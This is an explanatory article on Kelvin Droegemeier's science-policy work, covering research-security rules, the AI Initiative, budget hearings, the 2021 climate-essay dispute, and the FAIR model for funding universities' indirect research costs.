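The memorandum directs agencies to forbid their own employees from joining foreign talent programmes, but it does not forbid university researchers from joining them. Researchers who hide such ties can lose a grant or their eligibility for federal funding, and those who make deliberate false statements can be prosecuted. Researchers on federal grants must register for a permanent digital identifier, which helps distinguish people with similar names. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science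 funding must certify that they have a security programme covering computer systems, foreign travel and insider threats, with training on export controls where appropriate. The State Department must ensure that visa officers can consider foreign researchers' funding, past projects and planned work.

Droegemeier argued for these rules with examples. He told the House that reviewers had sent promising American proposals to China, and that groups had agreed to give good proposals poor scores so that others could do the work first. People had carried off biological samples. Some talent contracts required researchers to hide the arrangement from the agency funding them. These examples are good reasons for requiring disclosure, since an agency can't judge a conflict it doesn't know about, but they don't show how common the problem was. The FBI had more than 1,000 open cases linked to China, but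 some of these involved private companies, where Droegemeier thought much of the theft of intellectual property happened. He said that when people asked how widespread the problem was in research, the answer was "we don't really know".

Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, doubted that self-reporting would catch people who wanted to deceive, especially since talent programmes could change their names. Droegemeier agreed that disclosure needed audits, and wanted law enforcement to do them because universities lacked the information. The *Multisociety letter on foreign influence* (2019), from scientific societies, instead warned Droegemeier and four agency heads that an overly broad response would upset the balance between security and open collaboration. He shared part of that concern, and told the House that universities might add more checks than the government needed.

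The most serious objection concerned scientists of Chinese descent. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, had dismissed Chinese scientists in April 2019 after the National Institutes of Health raised concerns. When AIP's interviewer asked Droegemeier about many researchers' feeling that everyone of Chinese origin was under suspicion, he said that the country must not discriminate or discourage foreign students, but must also protect its research. He often pointed out that the Harvard professor whom the government had charged with lying about his Chinese ties was neither a Chinese citizen nor ethnically Chinese.

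The disclosure rules apply regardless of nationality, but they don't determine how investigators will choose whom to examine, and the visa checks apply only to foreigners. Droegemeier didn't help when he told the House that many people from other countries had not grown up with the openness and respect that research required, which he called American values. The Harvard case is a reminder that nationality is a poor guide to honesty. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, raised a more practical problem. Universities had told him that border officials were turning away researchers whom other parts of the government had already cleared.

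Joe Biden's administration kept the memorandum. OSTP published guidance on it in January 2022, according to COSSA's *OSTP Releases Guidance for NSPM-33, Long Awaited Research Security Roadmap*. The Association of American Universities (AAU) reported that Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, wanted rules that were clear enough for honest researchers to follow and did not fuel xenophobia. Keeping the policy suggests that both parties thought the problem was real, though the objections also seem to have been real, given Lander's conditions. Droegemeier counts the memorandum among his most exciting achievements at the White House, but he stresses that colleagues shaped the committee's work.

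### Artificial intelligence

On the day of Droegemeier's ceremonial swearing-in, Trump signed the order that began the American AI Initiative. The order provided no new money but directed agencies to make AI a research priority, give researchers better access to government data and computing, and prepare guidance on regulation, standards and training.

Droegemeier told the House Science Committee that Kratsios, who became the government's chief technology officer later that year, led the work. Droegemeier oversaw the office and defended its plans, including a proposal to double non-defence spending on AI and quantum research by fiscal 2022.

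In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. Droegemeier told Issues in Science and Technology that he thought 34 nations had signed on. The OECD itself announced 42 signatories, consisting of its 36 members at the time and six other countries.

He himself said little in detail about AI. In his long interview with AIP, it appears only in lists of subjects. At the House hearing, he mentioned cancer screening, retraining workers and simulating the coronavirus as uses for it. He spoke briefly of discrimination and misuse as risks, said the public had to trust AI systems, and repeated a military view that people must be able to turn off a system that goes wrong.

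### Defending the 2021 budget

That hearing, on 27 February 2020, was mainly about Trump's request for $142.2 billion in research and development funding. Droegemeier called it a 6% increase, while Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's Democratic chairwoman, called it a 9% cut. Both could be right, because he was comparing it with Trump's previous request and she was comparing it with what Congress had actually provided. Their percentages imply a previous request of about $134 billion and funding of about $156 billion. Johnson's comparison is a better guide to what would happen to laboratories, since they spend what Congress provides.

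The request favoured AI, quantum research and space exploration. It would have cut NSF by 6.5%, EPA research by 44%, and the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which supports work on weather forecasting, by 40%. It would also have closed ARPA-E, an agency that funds risky energy projects.

Droegemeier argued that the government had to choose priorities and that federal research could achieve more by working with companies, charities and universities. On climate, he said researchers had already paid to build good models and now needed faster computers to run them in finer detail. That was scientifically reasonable, since coarse grids represent clouds poorly, but it didn't explain why the Energy Department should cut its atmospheric research programme by 54%. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, answered the partnership argument by pointing out that if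 federal money attracts private money, spending less federal money should attract less private money. Droegemeier replied that lower priorities had to receive less money.

Republicans on the committee were kinder. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma praised the focus on new industries and reminded colleagues that Congress would make the final decision. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former Fermilab physicist, thought that even cuts Congress rejected could do harm, because agencies that spent months planning for them would not have good projects ready if their budgets grew. Droegemeier said that agencies did plan for larger appropriations, though not for the doubling that Foster wanted.

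Droegemeier was defending a budget that conflicted with his 2017 article, in which he had warned that the country could lose a generation of researchers because of short-term savings. A presidential appointee can hardly oppose the president's budget in public and keep the job. Johnson said she believed he was personally committed to science. In December 2020 Congress kept ARPA-E and gave NSF a small increase.

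### The pandemic and three months at NSF

Droegemeier joined the White House Coronavirus Task Force on 1 March 2020. Its doctors, especially Anthony Fauci and Deborah Birx, were its main scientific voices in public, while OSTP worked mostly in the background. OSTP helped set up a consortium that gave researchers free supercomputer time to study the virus, and it asked the National Academies urgent questions. On 1 April Harvey Fineberg, who chaired an Academies committee, wrote to Droegemeier that the limited evidence was consistent with normal breathing releasing the virus into the air. The letter shows that OSTP obtained useful advice early, but it doesn't show how much that advice changed the government's decisions.

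Droegemeier had also created a post at OSTP to handle contact with universities. He told Issues in Science and Technology that it proved valuable during the pandemic, when universities were doing research and helping with testing.

From 31 March to 22 June he was also acting director of NSF, between France Córdova and Sethuraman Panchanathan. He was a natural temporary choice because he knew the agency well from his years on the National Science Board. But it meant that he was running one of the agencies his White House office was supposed to coordinate, during a public health emergency. No major change in NSF policy is associated with his time there.

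### The climate papers

The last dispute of his term began inside his own office in November 2020, when David Legates and Ryan Maue, two Trump appointees at NOAA, moved to OSTP on temporary assignment. Legates, who had long questioned mainstream climate science, also took charge of the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research under OSTP's oversight, according to Physics Today's *Biden builds out administration-wide climate team*.

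In January 2021, nine essays disputing mainstream climate science appeared on outside websites with the seal of the Executive Office of the President and an OSTP copyright notice. According to one, belief in human-caused warming involves "a large measure of faith". Legates had requested the essays late in 2020 and hoped to have them on the White House website before Trump left office, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *White House reassigns officials who published papers questioning seriousness of climate change* (2021).

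Droegemeier had not approved them. His spokeswoman said he learned of them from reporters and was "outraged". On 12 January he removed both men from OSTP, and they returned to NOAA. Holdren thought Legates should lose his government job altogether and said the unauthorised use of the seal appeared to be illegal.

Droegemeier's response was quick and clear, and nothing suggests that he knew about the essays in advance. It is still awkward that a senior official in such a small office could recruit outside authors and prepare a series under its name without the director finding out. Legates's position may also have given him influence over the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on how climate change affects the country. Myron Ebell, a climate sceptic close to the administration, saw the essays as an attempt to steer the assessment.

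In November 2020, the month Legates and Maue arrived, Droegemeier appointed Betsy Weatherhead to direct that assessment, according to Talking Points Memo's *Biden WH Removes Trump-Era Climate Scientist From Top Research Role*. In response to the essays, she defended the previous assessment's conclusion that greenhouse gases are the main cause of climate change. Biden's officials later moved her to the Interior Department.

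## Return to university life and the indirect-cost plan

Droegemeier left the White House on 19 January 2021 and returned to the University of Oklahoma as a professor of meteorology, no longer running its research. He stayed involved in federal policy, testifying to the Senate on American innovation in 2021 and becoming an occasional consultant to NSF in August 2022.

That same month President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which is best known for subsidising semiconductor factories but also required a national science and technology strategy and a review of American research every four years. The House Science Committee held a hearing on the strategy and on competition with China in February 2023. *Written Testimony of Dr. Kelvin K. Droegemeier* (2023) recommended a four-year plan within a broad 25-year vision, because China plans that far ahead. Droegemeier also wanted agencies to suspend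 some research rules as an experiment, and he proposed a national training programme for scientists and technicians, modelled on the GI Bill for veterans. Its students would owe the country a period of service.

According to his figures, American universities awarded 41,071 doctorates in science and engineering in 2018, slightly more than the 39,768 that Chinese universities awarded. China was granting about 50% more patents than the United States, but he warned that many of them might have no market value.

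The weak point was his refusal to rank fields of research. He thought the country needed to pursue AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change research without choosing among them. Three years earlier, defending Trump's budget, he had told the same committee that lower priorities had to receive less money. A strategy without a ranking would be easier for every field to support but little help to anyone writing a budget.

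In 2023 MIT Press published Droegemeier's *Demystifying the Academic Research Enterprise*, a guide to becoming a successful scholar. He also left Oklahoma that year after 38 years on its faculty, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Kelvin K Droegemeier*, and returned to Illinois, where he had earned his doctorate. He is a professor there and special adviser to the chancellor for science and policy. He told *Issues in Science and Technology* that he works mostly on national policy, including indirect costs, paperwork and research security, on top of his "day job" as a professor.

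### What a 55% rate pays

A university negotiates its indirect-cost rate with the federal government and applies it to a base of direct costs. The base excludes large equipment, other capital spending and tuition, among other things, according to George Mason University's *Indirect Cost FAQs*. If a project has $1 million in its base, a university with a 55% rate receives another $550,000. Buying a $200,000 microscope for the same project would not increase that payment.

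The total award without the microscope is $1.55 million, so indirect costs make up about 35% of it. Many people hear "55%" and assume that more than half the grant goes to overhead. Droegemeier, Gordon-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *The Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) Model*, list this confusion among the reasons people distrust the system. They also mention suspicion that elite universities recover too much, and doubts about how universities spend the money.

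Under a 15% cap, the same project would bring in $150,000, or $400,000 less. The case for a cap is that the savings could pay for more research. An agency with $155 million could fund 100 such projects at the 55% rate and 134 at the 15% rate. But that works only if universities can still afford to do the projects, and they already covered $6.8 billion of indirect costs themselves in fiscal 2023, according to the Joint Associations Group's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on JAG Effort and FAIR Model* (2026). Since 1991 the government has limited the administrative part of the rate to 26%, so at least 29 points of a university's 55% rate must be for facilities.

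### From defending the system to replacing it

In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap on indirect costs in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, opposed the cap and called a House hearing. Droegemeier, then vice president for research at the university in Cole's district, testified that indirect costs were poorly understood but vital to research. Congress blocked the cap.

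NIH tried again in February 2025, this time with a cap of 15%. *Three Months on the Way to FAIR*, by Droegemeier, Snyder and colleagues, gives 4 February as the day they heard about it, but the notice (NIH, 2025) has a release date of 7 February. Droegemeier may have heard early or misremembered the date. He phoned Cole, who by then chaired the House Appropriations Committee, and decided that universities could not "just explain our way through" again.

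On 13 February he told university representatives that key Republicans would not support the existing system. Eleven days later he visited Cole with Leslie Belcher, a lobbyist who had been Cole's first chief of staff. Cole left the design of a replacement to the universities and promised to help if they could produce one.

The group met by phone at six on Thursday evenings, the only time its leaders were all free. On 8 April it became the Joint Associations Group, ten organisations representing universities, medical colleges, independent research institutes and others. One of them, the Science Philanthropy Alliance, contributed staff time but takes no position on the result. Droegemeier invited 26 experts, including people from industry and private foundations, to design the model, and all accepted.

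The experts split into two teams, one to revise the existing system and the other to design a new one. In May about 20 of them met at a Chicago airport hotel and cut four proposals to two, which they called "bookends" because they expected the answer to lie between them. The Joint Associations Group's *FAIR Cost Models* (2025) sets out both drafts, with placeholder percentages.

The simpler draft gave each type of institution a standard share of the total budget for support: 25% for universities, 35% for hospitals and 40% for independent institutes. Laboratory and clinical work added 7 percentage points. A university laboratory's share would be 32%, so one with $1 million in direct costs would receive about $471,000 for support, for a total budget of about $1.47 million.

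The detailed draft charged each project for what it used, such as floor space, safety checks and grant management. In its example, a square foot of wet laboratory cost $104 a year, compared with $69 for space without special equipment. So many budget lines made errors easy, and the draft's own sample budget for a cancer project counted $150,000 of salaries twice, which raised the total from about $507,000 to $674,000.

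More than 2,000 people attended each of two online meetings in June, and 176 institutions tested the drafts on their own accounts. Many complained that the detailed version would take too much work. At a second Chicago meeting, the experts deadlocked over how to charge for buildings. Kurt Marek, one of the experts, described "some tense moments" before they agreed on a compromise. They released the final Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model on 11 July 2025, according to AAMC's *Associations Release New Model for Funding Indirect Costs of Research*. Droegemeier's account dates the announcement to 15 July, when they presented the model at a town hall.

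### How FAIR divides the costs

The Joint Associations Group's *The Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) Model* (2025) replaces direct and indirect costs with three categories:

- **Research performance costs** are the old direct costs, such as salaries, supplies and travel.
- **Essential research performance support** covers regulatory compliance, award management, data and library services, and the space a project uses.
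- **General research operations** covers services such as payroll and purchasing that are hard to assign to one project. It is fixed at 15% of the total budget.

An institution would choose one of two options for all its federal research. Under the detailed option, it would charge each project for all four kinds of support. Under the simple option, a flat 10% of the total budget would cover space and data services, and the institution would charge separately for compliance and award management.

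The 15% for general operations is a share of the whole budget, and the payments for support are added to it, so it differs from a 15% cap. The table shows the $1 million example reworked, with invented support charges in the FAIR rows.

| Method | Paid beyond the $1 million | Share of total award |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negotiated 55% rate | $550,000 | 35% |
| 15% cap | $150,000 | 13% |
| FAIR simple, no separate charges | $333,000 | 25% |
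| FAIR simple, $60,000 in separate charges | $413,000 | 29% |
| FAIR detailed, $100,000 in support charges | $294,000 | 23% |
| FAIR detailed, $400,000 in support charges | $647,000 | 39% |

For the last row, the $1.4 million in research and support costs must make up 85% of the budget, so the total is $1.4 million ÷ 0.85, or about $1.647 million. To match the old $550,000, a university would need $317,500 in support charges under the detailed option, or $162,500 in separate charges under the simple one.

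### Transparency and its price

FAIR would make it easier to see what the government is paying for. A mathematician who needs an office would no longer have the same indirect-cost rate as a biologist who needs ventilated laboratories and an animal-care committee. Droegemeier compares support costs to a restaurant's electricity, which customers pay for when they order a steak.

The plan's weakness is the extra accounting it requires. The Joint Associations Group accepts that some institutions will face "potentially significant upfront staffing and other costs", and proposes a two-year transition. Farin Kamangar of Morgan State University, another of the experts, pointed out that universities would have to change software they had used for decades and retrain their staff. Abolishing rate negotiations would save work later, but universities would still have to document their calculations for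 auditors. The added work is awkward for Droegemeier, who has spent years campaigning against paperwork, though administrators would do most of it, not researchers.

The plan would also affect institutions unevenly because the 15% for general operations is an average across them. Those with unusually high general costs would lose money on that part, while those with low costs would gain. Neither the group's summary of the final model nor the organisers' account gives the financial results of the 176 tests, so it is hard to tell which institutions would gain overall.

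The plan also creates a bad incentive by rewarding higher support charges. Because the payment for general operations is a share of the total, each extra dollar of support charges raises it by about 18 cents. In the table, the project with $400,000 in support charges gets about $53,000 more for services like payroll than the one with $100,000, even if it employs the same number of people. Audits could limit padding, but they wouldn't remove the incentive.

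Droegemeier and his colleagues don't promise that FAIR will save taxpayers money. They leave it to Congress and the administration to decide how much of the true cost the government should pay, which is reasonable but doesn't settle the question that started the dispute.

### Courts, Congress and the budget office in late 2026

The 15% caps sought by NIH, NSF, and the Energy and Defense departments have not taken effect. A federal judge temporarily blocked the NIH policy within days and permanently blocked it on 4 April 2025, according to *Facilities Administrative Costs*, a timeline from the Association of American Medical Colleges. An appeals court upheld that decision on 5 January 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026) explains. The judges unanimously found that NIH had broken both the law and its own procedures,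 Facilities Dive reported.

Congress has not adopted the FAIR model, but its spending laws for fiscal 2026 blocked changes to indirect costs, which gave the Joint Associations Group time to seek the model's adoption in fiscal 2027. The group wants the model written into law so that later administrations can't easily change it. SRAI's *Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management* (2026), a presentation for research administrators, describes new models as "pushed to the future" and suggests fiscal 2029 as a possible start.

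The White House budget office would have to change its government-wide grant rules for FAIR to work. After meetings there in 2025, Droegemeier thought the two sides were "not oceans apart", but according to the SRAI presentation, there was no sign that the office was preparing its own model. In *Science*, a July 2026 report to the president, Kratsios (2026) still wanted to "rein in indirect cost recovery that supports administrative bloat".

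The budget office had proposed a broader rewrite of the grant rules in May. Harvard objected that it would politicise funding, according to Sweet (2026) in *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*. The rule was still a proposal on 7 December, when McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* that experts warned it would undercut peer review.

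Droegemeier's prediction that defending the old system would fail has therefore not come true so far. The appeals court relied partly on a restriction that Congress first passed after the 2017 dispute, so the earlier defence he contributed to was still protecting universities eight years later. But the restriction lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Having an alternative ready may have helped persuade members to renew it, and the Joint Associations Group says it helped secure the 2026 language.

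### Who is to blame for the trouble

Droegemeier has been more critical of universities than many of his allies in this fight. In November 2025 he told science writers in Chicago that "throwing money at the problem" would not secure the future of American research, according to *Droegemeier*, an interview published by the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing. He thinks universities have lost public trust by not living up to their stated values, citing students who refused to allow a chapter of Turning Point USA, a conservative group. He called the current pressure a useful "wake-up call".

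He exempted research from this criticism, saying that researchers still follow their values. That makes cutting research funding an odd remedy, because a laboratory that loses its funding has no control over which student groups its university allows.

He also complains that research rules pile up like the tax code, and that China needs only to "scare us" to make the government write more of them. Memorandum 33, from his time at the White House, was one such response. He has since worked on a fast-track National Academies study of how to reduce regulation, and he serves on the Academies' Committee on Science, Engineering and Public Policy. He is also a member of the Defense Department's Science, Technology and Innovation Board, according to the board's *Kelvin Droegemeier*.

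Droegemeier wants the government to support bold ideas and accept that it will sometimes spend a lot on a project that fails. Kratsios's report takes a similar position and proposes "golden tickets" that would let a single reviewer champion an unusual proposal. But Droegemeier conceded to Issues in Science and Technology that large, risky projects are hard to justify when budgets are tight. Cuts make bolder research less likely, though more money alone may not produce it.

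Others are more concerned about the cuts. The Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026) agrees with him about lost trust, paperwork and timid reviewing, but argues that the administration is holding up money Congress has approved and depriving research agencies of funds and staff. Marek, who helped design FAIR, called the caps "an existential threat" to independent institutes like his, which get about 95% of their revenue from federal grants and have no tuition income.

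A separate lawsuit over NIH grants supports the charge that good research was being held up. In December 2025 the agency agreed to give more than 5,000 paused or rejected applications its ordinary review. It decided 528 of them that day and approved 499, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Association of American Medical Colleges v. National Institutes of Health*. The first batch may not be typical of the rest, but those 499 projects were held up by a lack of money rather than a lack of public trust in universities.

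In January 2026, Droegemeier told Touchstone (2026), in *What's the state of the research landscape?*, that the proposed caps were more severe and more widespread than earlier ones, and that only the government would pay for research with no clear commercial use. He listed "problematic" federal budgets alongside a $36 trillion national debt among the country's challenges, but still described wasteful compliance rules as one of the biggest obstacles to getting more from existing funds.
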